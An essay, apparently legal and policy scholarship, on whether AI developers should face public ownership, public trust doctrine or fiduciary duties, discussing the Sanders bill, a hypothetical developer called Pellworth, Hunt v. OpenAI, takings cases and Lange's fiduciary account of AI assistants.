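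President Trump and OpenAI have proposed giving the public a share of the profits but much less control. OpenAI's policy paper, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates to 6 April, called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. By July Altman was discussing a 5% government stake in OpenAI, with other developers contributing similar amounts to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. In June Trump had talked about making the public a partner in the companies. According to Fortune (2026), his officials disagreed about how to do this, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring a national wealth fund and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferring to put shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of savings account for children.

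Later in the year, TIME magazine asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said it might. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he firmly ruled out nationalising them. His model was the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* describes that deal as $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company's shares, with no board seat.

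A Pellworth shareholder's share of the votes can differ greatly from their share of the dividends. Suppose the founder owns 15 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 100 million shares with one vote each. The founder has 150 million of the 250 million votes, or 60%. Pellworth pays $2.3 billion in dividends this year, divided equally among all shares, so the founder receives $300 million, or about 13%. The founder wants to accept the conglomerate's higher offer for the company. The sale needs a majority of all votes, so the founder's votes are enough to approve it.

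| What the public receives | Public's dividends | Public's votes | Founder's votes | Can the public block the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each class, as in the Senate bill | $1.15 billion | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| Half of all shares, but without votes | $1.15 billion | None | 60% | No |
| 5% of all shares, with one vote each | $115 million | 2.4% | 58.6% | No |
| One "golden share" that carries only a veto over a sale | None | None, apart from the veto | 60% | Yes |

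The non-voting shares bring in as much money as the Senate bill would, but they leave the founder free to sell the company without anyone's approval. The golden share brings in no money, but it stops the sale. Under a 2025 deal, the U.S. government already holds a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

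A 50% stake would probably give the commission more than a veto. In Delaware, the candidates with the most votes ordinarily become directors, even without a majority of all shares. If even a few private shareholders didn't vote, the commission could elect the whole board. It would then decide whom Pellworth serves and what its engineers train the system to do, as well as whether to sell.

The argument from contribution cannot justify this much control. At most it supports the non-voting shares, and it fits even those imperfectly, because writers and programmers all over the world produced the training data but the Senate bill would pay only people in the United States. Sanders' case for the votes is the argument from power. His office complains that a few billionaires decide the future of AI with no democratic input. That complaint would be just as true if the billionaires had written all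 the training data themselves.

Public shareholding also gives the government a reason to protect the companies it ought to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the government $6 billion, which is small beside federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. With a 50% stake, the same rule would cost $150 billion, and voters who had come to expect a yearly cheque might notice the loss. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who warns that a government with a stake in a developer may hesitate to act against it. It also quotes the technologists Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who think public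 ownership would increase companies' influence over the government.

The Senate bill tries to limit this conflict by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue failing companies and barring commissioners from working for an AI company for five years after they leave. Neither rule stops Congress from favouring an industry that pays for voters' health care. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it and almost no chance of passing. The small stakes that Trump and Altman discussed are more likely, and they would give the public some money but practically no control.

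### Danger without consent

Some developers believe that their systems could help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The victims of such an attack would include many people who have never used the systems. According to the argument from imposed risk, nobody may expose others to grave danger unless those people have agreed to it or have a say in how much danger is acceptable. A developer cannot ask everyone for consent, so on this view it should give the public a say through some form of public control.

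A strict rule that people must consent to any risk imposed on them would forbid many ordinary activities, including driving near pedestrians and flying over towns. The law usually requires care instead, and makes people pay for the harm they cause. A pedestrian can sue a careless driver, but the driver does not hold his car in trust for pedestrians.

Nozick strongly defended property and wanted as little government as possible, but he accepted that people may stop an owner from using his property dangerously before he has hurt anyone. He discusses a man with epilepsy whose driving would endanger others. Nozick argues that they may forbid him to drive but should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

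Liability alone may be too weak for the worst dangers, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a new model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it considered only its own losses, it would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the danger entirely, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm worth fifty times its cost. Money also cannot fully repair harm that includes deaths.

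Safety law can fill this gap without changing who owns the system. American nuclear plants need a licence before they operate, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up compulsory accident insurance. Private companies still own many of the plants and keep the profits. A similar law could require Pellworth to pass safety tests before releasing a model, and to carry insurance or contribute to a common fund. Public ownership would not in itself make the model safer; the Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

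A trust might help where regulators know too little to write a good rule. Pellworth's engineers may discover a danger that no safety test covers. If no law applies, an ordinary company may weigh the danger mainly by its own possible losses. A trustee for the public would have to give full weight to possible harm to strangers and report the danger to whoever supervised the trust. But a law that made developers report new dangers and let a regulator halt a release might have the same effect. Trustees would also still be deciding for people who had never agreed to the risk. A legislature has a better claim to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper services.

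### The case for private control

Defenders of the proprietary view can begin with Locke, who rejected property in political power but defended property in things. In the *Second Treatise* he argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick replaced Locke's theory with a historical test, under which a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly or received it voluntarily from someone entitled to it, and past injustices call for correction. Under this test, how much the owner has or how useful it would be to others does not matter in itself.

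Pellworth hired its engineers, bought or rented its computers and trained its own system. Nozick gives a similar example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher has not made anyone worse off, since other people can still get the materials and would have had no drug without him. Nozick contrasts him with someone who owns the only waterhole left in a desert after the others have dried up. That owner may not charge whatever he likes, because his ownership now leaves other people worse off than if nobody had claimed the water.

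When Pellworth launches its system, it resembles the researcher, because its copy of the internet leaves the original for others and rivals can train their own models if they can afford the computers. This changes as people come to depend on the system. A hospital that has dismissed its planning staff and discarded its old software cannot simply return to where it was before Pellworth existed. But the hospital made that choice itself, and rival products exist, so Pellworth is still not in the same position as the owner of the last waterhole.

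Nozick's test also depends on how the company acquired its materials. The Senate bill alleges that a few oligarchs "have essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. If a developer took copyrighted books unlawfully, Nozick's principle of correction would require it to compensate their authors, but not obviously to give half the company to the U.S. Treasury.

Investors need some assurance that they will keep what they pay for. In *An AI Trojan Horse*, a newsletter piece hostile to the industry, Oligarch Watch says that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and expects to burn $218 billion through 2029. Few people would lend or invest such sums without the hope of a large return. An investor who pays $100 million for a tenth of a young developer values the firm at $1 billion. Once the firm's AI receipts passed $200 million, the Senate bill would cut her stake to a twentieth,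 and the firm would have to be worth $2 billion before she got her money back. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders' idea a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

The need for investment is a stronger reason to protect profits than to protect votes. Many people own shares in Google's parent company that carry no votes. Founders may care more about control, and some might not start a company if they expected to lose it. But a rule that limited only a few decisions, such as selling the company or secretly changing its system's answers, would leave most of the reward in place.

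Private control also spreads power beyond the government. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that people are freer to oppose their rulers when those rulers do not also control their livelihoods. Pellworth can refuse a government that demands an unrestricted copy of its system for mass surveillance, and if it gives in, another developer may still refuse. Under the Senate bill, a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress would control every list of candidates for the commission. It could fill four of the seven seats with its own members, who could outvote the other three in every AI company at once. The bill's limits on dismissal would give those commissioners some independence, but a party could still choose people it expected to be loyal.

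This is the best argument against government ownership, but it is weaker against a trust with private trustees. Trustees who answered to a court rather than a president could also refuse the surveillance demand, and they would have a duty to refuse if it went against the public's purposes. Private ownership leaves Pellworth free to refuse or agree, and a large government contract is a good reason to agree. Private ownership is an even weaker check when only a few companies have the most capable systems and all of them want the government's business.

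Finally, lawmakers can deal with particular abuses through regulation, without deciding who should own the system. A law could require Pellworth to give long notice before it cuts off a hospital, and to give reasons before it closes a political party's account. It could also make the company disclose the standing instructions that its chief executive wants to hide. Sanders and Schneier take this approach when they compare AI companies to airlines and drug companies, which the government regulates without owning.

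A rule has to describe what it forbids, however, so companies can often find a way round it. If Pellworth had to give reasons for closing the party's account, it could leave the account open but make the service unbearably slow, and the party's lawyers would need another rule to stop it. A trustee who slowed the service would have to justify doing so by the purposes of the trust, even if no rule forbade it. But those purposes would have to be clear enough to guide the trustee. From "the benefit of the public", Pellworth could infer that it must not sabotage a candidate, but not whether to give its last spare computers to the hospital or the ministry.

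## Whether the public trust doctrine can reach AI systems

Under the public trust doctrine in American law, a state holds certain resources, chiefly navigable waters and the land beneath them, for the public and cannot freely give them away. This trust can bind property without anyone having signed a deed. Courts have extended the doctrine from oyster beds to lakes, beaches and groundwater, and some lawyers want to extend it to data and AI. It is a poor fit for a developer's model weights because it mainly restricts what governments can do with things they already hold. It is a better fit for some of what developers get from governments, such as water and public records.

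### From the seashore to Mono Lake

Histories of the doctrine usually begin with the *Institutes*, a textbook of Roman law that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. It lists air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to everyone by the law of nature. English courts later held that the Crown owned the beds of tidal waters for the benefit of its subjects, and after independence the American states took over the Crown's position. *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, describes an early American case. In 1821 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a landowner keep the public away from an oyster bed in the tidal Raritan River, even though he had planted the oysters himself.

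In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including all of Chicago's outer harbour. Four years later the legislature took the land back, and the railroad claimed it was too late to do so. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a state may part with a piece of lake bed if this improves the public's use of the water, as a pier does, or does not substantially impair the public interest in the rest. But the state may not give up control of an entire harbour. One legislature cannot bind later ones in this way, because they might need to manage the harbour differently, so the state could revoke the grant at any time. Field added that the state might have to pay for improvements the railroad had made.

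He admitted he could cite no earlier decision striking down such a grant. Justice Shiras, dissenting with two colleagues, had thought it settled that a state could sell its lake beds as freely as its other land.

*The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), by the University of Michigan law professor Joseph Sax, turned the doctrine into a tool of environmental law. Sax listed three restrictions that people often thought the doctrine placed on a government: to keep the property open to the general public, not to sell it even at a fair price, and to maintain it for particular kinds of use. He wanted judges to be suspicious when officials moved a resource from wide public use to narrow private use, and to insist that the legislature make such a choice openly, but not to apply the three restrictions rigidly. One of his models was a 1966 case in which Massachusetts's highest court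 cancelled a lease of public land on Mount Greylock for a ski resort because the legislature had never clearly approved a commercial development there. Huq notes that Sax thought the doctrine had no content of its own and was a name for judges' concerns about "the insufficiencies of the democratic process".

A year later, in *Marks v. Whitney* (1971), the California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to private land. Marks owned tidelands, the strip between high and low tide, under a title that California had granted in 1874. He planned to fill them in and build, leaving his neighbour Whitney a seven-foot path to the bay. The court held that the sale had not included the public's rights in the land. Marks kept his title, but the public still had the right to sail, fish and swim there, and could have an interest in leaving the land in its natural state. The legislature could modify or end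 these uses. *Marks v. Whitney Expands the Scope of Protection for Lands*, a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, stressed that any member of the public could raise the trust in court.

Los Angeles had permits dating from 1940 to divert streams that feed Mono Lake, and the lake was shrinking. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court described the core of the doctrine as the state's continuing authority to supervise its navigable waters. The state could therefore reconsider permits it had already granted, and the city had no vested right to diversions that harmed the trust. But the court did not order the city to stop. As Heydinger points out in the law journal *Environs*, the court required the state to protect the public's interests only "whenever feasible". The state water board took until 1994 to set new limits.

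### Comparing an AI system with a harbour

These cases share four elements: a resource in which the whole public has an interest, a government that holds it as trustee, public uses that the trust protects, and limits on disposing of the resource. All four are hard to establish for Pellworth's system.

Unlike Lake Michigan, Pellworth's weights are man-made and can be copied at will. Huq, who wants to apply the doctrine to data, argues that the line between natural and man-made resources is not sharp, since private investment nearby made Chicago's lake bed valuable. Huq also argues that courts protect trust resources because exclusive private use may spoil them for the public, not simply because they might run out. Illinois courts give the first argument some support by applying the doctrine to city parks, although they review decisions about land that was never under water more leniently.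 The second argument is less convincing for weights. A railroad that owns a harbour can keep others from using it, but Pellworth's ownership of its weights does not stop a rival from training its own.

The lack of a public trustee is a bigger obstacle. Marks's title came from California, and Los Angeles took its water under state permits, so each received something the state already held for the public, whereas Pellworth did not receive its weights from anyone. Even a system that a government built for itself might fall outside the doctrine. In *Illinois Central*, Field quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Joseph Bradley about two things New Jersey owned, the state house at Trenton and the land under the state's waters. Bradley thought New Jersey held the underwater land by a quite different kind of title, in trust for navigation and fishing.

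New Jersey has since gone unusually far in applying the doctrine to private owners. In *Raleigh Avenue Beach Association v. Atlantis Beach Club* (2005), its supreme court required a private club to open its dry sand to the public for a reasonable fee, because people needed that sand to enjoy the wet sand and the sea, where they already had rights. A similar argument might work against Pellworth in a narrow case. If the benefits ministry accepted claims only through Pellworth's system, citizens would need that system to reach a public service, much as beachgoers needed the club's sand to enjoy the sea. A court might then stop Pellworth from turning claimants away, but it would have no reason to interfere with the firm's work for banks.

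The public also has no long history of using the weights. People had sailed and fished in American waters for centuries before judges protected their right to do so, whereas Pellworth has always kept its weights secret. Under *Marks*, a court could add new uses to the list of those protected. But the doctrine's traditional remedy is to open the resource to everyone, which would be reckless if the system could help someone make a biological weapon.

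Field's limits on disposal look more promising, since a hospital's subscription to an AI system resembles the grant of a pier, and a sale of the whole company resembles the grant of a harbour. But a developer that publishes its weights even once loses control of them entirely, unlike a state that gives away one pier and still controls the rest of the harbour. A trust over weights would therefore have to treat a single release as seriously as a sale of the company.

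### Data, spectrum and water

Other resources that matter to AI fit the doctrine better than weights do.

| Resource | Who holds it now | Does one use crowd out others? | What a public trust could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's harbour bed | The state | Yes | A grant of the whole |
| Radio spectrum | The federal government, which licenses it | Yes | The terms and sale of licences |
| Water for cooling data centres | The state, which often issues permits | Yes | How much a data centre may draw |
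| Hospital records that a state has collected | The state | No | A permanent or exclusive grant to one developer |
| Location data from phone apps | Private firms | No | Training and other uses, once a statute creates the trust |
| Data centres | Mostly private firms | Yes | Little, beyond their use of public resources |
| Pellworth's weights | Pellworth | No | Nothing, unless a statute creates the trust |

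Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other. The federal Communications Act lets licensees use a channel for a limited period without owning it, so the government can grant the use of a channel and later take it back. An AI developer needs no such licence to train or run a model.

States that follow the Mono Lake decision could apply the public trust doctrine to a data centre's water use without new law. If a permit let a data centre draw so much cooling water that a protected lake began to shrink, the state could reconsider the permit. That would give officials a say over the data centre's water supply, but not over who uses the AI system or what it outputs.

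Huq would begin with personal data. A state or city would pass a law declaring that data about its residents, starting with location data, belongs to the public. The government would hold the legal title, but companies would keep the data on their own machines, so officials could not browse it. Companies could keep using the data if they paid a fee and accepted conditions, such as not training facial recognition on people's photographs. A public official acting as data trustee could demand an account of how a company used the data, ask a court to stop a misuse, or recover the data. New York took a small step in this direction in 2019, when it began requiring ride-hailing firms to hand over trip records, though it does not claim to own them.

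Such a trust would control some of the data used to train an AI system, but not the finished system. A city could stop Pellworth from training on data about its residents' movements, but most of the text in a large model's training data comes from elsewhere. Taking data back out of a trained model is also difficult, because nobody can easily separate one person's photographs from the model's billions of numbers. The Federal Trade Commission dealt with this in 2021 by requiring Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had trained on its users' pictures.

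Government records are the closest parallel to Chicago's harbour. Suppose a legislature gave Pellworth a permanent, exclusive right to train on the state's hospital records. Patients supplied those records to a public service, and a later legislature might want to let other researchers use them. A judge could borrow much of Field's reasoning and hold that a legislature may license the records for one project but cannot bind its successors to a single company for ever. This would still stretch the doctrine, which courts have applied to land, water, air and wildlife.

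### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, tried to apply the doctrine directly to a developer. Representing himself, he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. His five claims under Hawaii law were public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he agreed with a columnist that no level of government had a realistic plan for dealing with AI's risks.

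Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts had already developed the legal framework for his case. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes his brief, which relied on the state's public trust cases and on the 2024 Nāwahine settlement, in which Hawaii agreed to cut transport emissions after young people sued its transportation department. But unlike OpenAI, the defendant in that case was a state agency.

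In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint on 17 September, holding that Hunt lacked standing. He had described harms to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture that might happen, but had not shown that they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He also had not explained how banning OpenAI would prevent those harms while other companies kept offering similar systems.

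A court without jurisdiction would normally stop there, but Judge Jill Otake also explained why Hunt could not fix the public trust claim by rewriting it. Hawaii's doctrine rests on an article of the state constitution that requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to conserve natural resources. It therefore concerns the duties of government bodies, so Hunt could not use it against a private company. He had argued that public agencies in Hawaii use OpenAI's products, but he had not sued any of them.

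Otake dismissed the public trust claim without leave to amend and gave Hunt until 8 October to revise the other four. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an injunction, and on 9 October Otake ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The surviving claims concerned nuisance, negligence and product safety, so they could not establish that OpenAI held anything in trust.

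The decision does not bind other courts, and Hawaii's supreme court has the final say on the meaning of the state's constitution. Otake also did not need to decide whether an AI system could ever be a trust resource, because OpenAI's status as a private company was enough to settle the matter. The trustee itself can still sue private companies. Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration’s Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit* describes Hawaii's case against BP, Shell and other oil companies for harm to "public trust resources", among other claims. The federal government tried to stop the state from suing and lost in April 2026, as the *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) records. In the oil case, Hawaii is protecting trust property from outsiders, just as the aunt who manages her niece's field can sue a trespasser. To bring a similar claim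 against OpenAI, the state would need to show damage to its water, air or another resource it holds in trust.

### Creating the trust by statute

Courts are unlikely to find that AI systems are already held in public trust, but a legislature could create such a trust by statute. The statute would have to define which systems it covers, perhaps by the computing power used to train them, name a trustee, and list and rank the public purposes. It would also need rules on sale, licensing and release, and would have to give someone the power to enforce them. Huq expects more from states and cities than from a gridlocked Congress, but a patchwork of local trusts would be awkward for a system that runs everywhere from the same weights.

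Pellworth's shareholders would object that the law took their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Huq argues that a trust in personal data would avoid the problem because nobody owns mere facts. He relies on *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which the Supreme Court refused copyright to the listings in a telephone directory. But a developer's weights are usually trade secrets, which can count as property even without copyright.

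The Court established this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its safety research, and objected to a law that let the agency publish the research and use it to assess rival companies' products. The Court held that the government could owe compensation for data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. The government owed nothing for data submitted later, because by then the law allowed disclosure and Monsanto had handed over the data anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

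A government that seized or published Pellworth's existing weights would therefore probably have to pay for them, and the bill could be large. If investors valued the company at 25 times the $2.3 billion it pays in dividends, buying all of it would cost $57.5 billion. A trust that covered only systems trained after the law took effect would be easier to defend, because developers would know the terms before they invested.

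Even then, the government could not necessarily demand the weights as a condition of doing business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that a rule requiring raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking. It also held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A court would have to decide whether a powerful AI system was closer to a hazardous product, like the pesticides in *Monsanto*, or to an ordinary one, like raisins.

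Limits on sale cost the government less in compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that traders had obtained legally before the ban. The traders could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. A law that stopped Pellworth from selling its system to the conglomerate but let it keep running the system for profit might survive on the same grounds.

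A state does not have to compensate owners for restrictions that were part of their title from the start. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the owner of two beachfront lots challenged a new law that stopped him from building on them. The Court held that a state must pay when it deprives land of all economic value, unless "background principles" of its property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. The public trust doctrine can supply such a principle. In 2002 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a compensation claim from a company that wanted to build houses over tidelands in Seattle. But a trust over Pellworth's weights that a legislature created today would not qualify as a background principle, because it was not part of Pellworth's title from the start.

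### Common heritage beneath the sea

States declared the deep seabed common before anyone had a mine there, so they had no existing owners to compensate. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed the idea in 1967. In the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), states agreed that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the "common heritage of mankind". No country or company may claim it. An international authority controls mining there on behalf of humanity and must provide for sharing the benefits.

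The international rule on seabed minerals is a closer model than Chicago's harbour for the idea that AI should belong to everyone, because its beneficiaries include people in every country. But the minerals had no owners when states made the rule, whereas developers already control their AI systems. The rule also depends on states' consent. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

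Declaring a kind of information to be common heritage may achieve even less. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, declared the human genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense". American officials kept granting patents on isolated human genes until the Supreme Court stopped them in 2013.

### Lazarus and Huffman against the doctrine

Richard Lazarus, an environmental law scholar, shared many of Sax's aims but thought the doctrine had outlived its usefulness. In *Changing Conceptions of Property and Sovereignty in Natural Resources* (1986), he argued that environmentalists had needed it when statutes were few and courts seldom let citizens challenge officials. By the 1980s they had pollution laws, easier access to the courts and closer judicial review of agencies. He worried that talk of state ownership distracted people from a better reason to protect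 a lake, which is that a government may prevent harm to its citizens no matter who owns the water.

The present resembles the old conditions in that American law on AI is still thin, but environmental lawyers could take the doctrine straight to a judge. Anyone who wants a trust over Pellworth's weights needs a statute first, and a legislature willing to pass one could instead ban the sale to the conglomerate or the chief executive's secret instruction. Huq's better answer is that a trustee can keep supervising how people use a resource after the legislature has made its rules, and can act against officials as well as companies. If the government demanded a copy of Pellworth's system for mass surveillance, a trustee with that power could go to court to stop it.

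In *Speaking of Inconvenient Truths* (2007), James Huffman, a former dean of Lewis & Clark Law School in Oregon, argued that neither Roman nor English law had stopped rulers from granting shores and waters to private owners. On his account, the public's traditional right was limited, much like a right of way for boats and fishing. He objected that judges who enlarge this right take property without paying and make policy that should be left to elected legislatures.

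Courts have sometimes protected owners who relied on the old rules. In 1980, the California Supreme Court applied the trust to tidelands at Berkeley but exempted areas that owners had already filled in. On the objection that the doctrine is undemocratic, Huq points out that nobody wants elected leaders to have complete power over the police or the running of elections, so limits on their control of public resources need not be undemocratic either. When a legislature creates a trust, elected representatives also vote for it. Huffman's history is harder to answer in the case of AI. If the public's right in a river began as a right of way that people had used for centuries, judges had an existing right to expand, but the public has never had even a limited right of that kind in a developer's weights.

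## Fiduciary duties to users, shareholders and humanity

A public trust over Pellworth's weights would probably need a statute, but a fiduciary duty may not. Courts sometimes infer one from how two people have dealt with each other. If a financial adviser persuades a widow to leave all her investments to his judgment, he may owe her loyalty even if their contract never mentions it. A developer might owe a similar duty to the people who rely on its system. Its directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and OpenAI has claimed to owe one to humanity.

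### What makes someone a fiduciary

A fiduciary must use his discretion for another person's benefit, because he has undertaken to act for her and she cannot easily check his decisions or protect herself from them. He may give that undertaking by signing a trust deed or simply by the way he behaves. A shopkeeper, by contrast, may look after his own interests and expect his customers to look after theirs.

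Discretion and vulnerability do not create a fiduciary duty unless the party with discretion has also undertaken to act on the other's behalf. Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that employers have great power over their workers' lives without being their fiduciaries. This is because employers never promised to run the firm for their workers.

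*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two reasons why the law expects more of a fiduciary than of a shopkeeper. People who give someone else power over their bodies or savings can suffer badly if that person abuses it. A contract also cannot cover every decision in advance. For example, a patient under anaesthetic cannot renegotiate when the surgeon finds something unexpected. A broad duty lets a court fill gaps in the contract afterwards.

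Lawyers classify fiduciary duties in different ways. Lange lists four, and an aunt who holds a field on trust for her young niece could breach any of them.

| Duty | What it requires | How the aunt could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting her own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the child's | She rents the field to herself |
| Care | Making competent decisions and finding out what she needs to know | She never asks what similar fields rent for |
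| Good faith | Using her powers only for the purposes of the trust | She turns away cattle farmers because she is a vegetarian |
| Candour | Disclosing what the child, or whoever acts for her, needs to know | She hides the fact that the tenant has stopped paying |

The aunt breaches her duty of loyalty even if she pays a fair rent, because she is on both sides of the deal and nobody can rely on her judgment about it. If Pellworth owed these duties to its customers, the chief executive's secret instruction would therefore breach the duty of loyalty even if it never changed an answer that mattered to them. Hiding the instruction would also breach the duty of candour.

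### Information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argued that many online companies resemble doctors and lawyers. A patient has to trust her doctor because she cannot judge the treatment herself. Online companies also encourage people to trust them but keep their methods secret, so users cannot tell what will happen to their information. Balkin concluded that these companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though perhaps lighter ones than a doctor owes.

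Balkin also hoped to solve a constitutional problem. American companies can challenge privacy laws as restrictions on free speech, since the laws limit what companies may do with information. But a lawyer has no free-speech right to publish a client's secrets, and he thought the same reasoning could apply to a company that owed its users similar duties.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, questioned how much could be achieved by comparing online companies to fiduciaries such as doctors. Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Because the interests of users and shareholders often conflict, they feared that a duty to users would leave the company with divided loyalties. Facebook's income came from advertisers, and Balkin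 had ruled out dismantling the advertising model. Khan and Pozen added that Facebook does not need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends, whereas a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her.

Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, answers the point about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Under Balkin's proposal, the company would owe duties to users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Directors must keep the company within the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so they would have to make the company honour its duties to users. Financial firms already work this way. BlackRock, a Delaware company, managed $8.68 trillion for its clients at the end of 2020. It owes duties to those clients, while its directors owe duties to its shareholders.

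Balkin took a similar position in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), calling his proposal fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. He had earlier assumed in conversation that those duties would have to give way in important respects, according to a footnote in Khan and Pozen's article that Tuch quotes. In 2020 he also predicted that his model would transform existing businesses, and said it could not replace competition law.

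Tuch is right about company law, since any regulation that costs money would otherwise conflict with directors' duties. It is less clear how much Facebook would change, because a weak duty could leave its advertising business almost untouched, while a strict one could make parts of it illegal. Tuch accepts this and suggests that people who want Facebook to change should welcome a strict duty. Khan and Pozen worry that legislators would choose a weak one and then consider the problem solved. A 2016 proposal by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, gives them some grounds for this. Under it, companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries in return for relief from many state and local privacy laws, a bargain Pozen criticised in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books.

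No court had recognised an information fiduciary at common law when the LPE Project published *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*. The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog wrote in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that privacy law still imposed no duty of loyalty, though legislators were seriously considering one.

### Lange on AI assistants

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute contrasted AI development with medicine. A doctor has a patient whose interests come first, whereas AI developers had nobody in that position. Personal AI assistants have weakened the contrast, because many people now spend months consulting the same system about their health, work and worries.

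Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant that remembers users' troubles and appears to care about them is a fiduciary for those users. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect the training or easily tell whose interests an answer serves, and they grow more dependent as they share more about themselves. Because the assistant's design invites users to rely on it, the design implies an undertaking to act in their interests. Lange notes that fiduciary law often enforces such an undertaking even if the written terms disclaim it.

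Three factors show how strong the undertaking is: what the developer built the assistant for, how much it encourages users to disclose, and how long it expects them to stay. Someone who once asks a chatbot to convert a recipe has little claim. But an ordinary assistant would qualify if a person has used it for months and set it up with her own instructions, even if nobody markets it as a companion. All four duties then apply, although a developer owes more care and candour to people who confide in a companion than to people who use a tool for spreadsheets.

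The developer's conflict of interest comes from training. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well on some measure, and Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure. Measuring whether users actually benefit creates no conflict. Users' own ratings are a poor guide because people tend to reward flattery, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows about the flattery and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Measuring how long people stay or how much they spend creates a conflict from the start, because the developer's own interests then enter its decisions about what users see. As with the aunt's lease, Lange counts this as a breach even if no user is harmed.

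Fiduciary law requires the developer to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, to keep the conflict from affecting its judgment if it can't, and to stop the conflicted activity if that also fails. To protect the developer's judgment, Lange suggests separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, having independent reviewers check the training, and recording why staff made each decision. But he doubts that these safeguards are enough with current methods. An outsider can distinguish a financial adviser's commission from her advice, but engagement may shape the assistant's answers in ways that nobody can separate out afterwards. Stopping the conflicted activity could mean no longer training on measures of engagement rather than closing the service, since Lange allows developers to make a profit.

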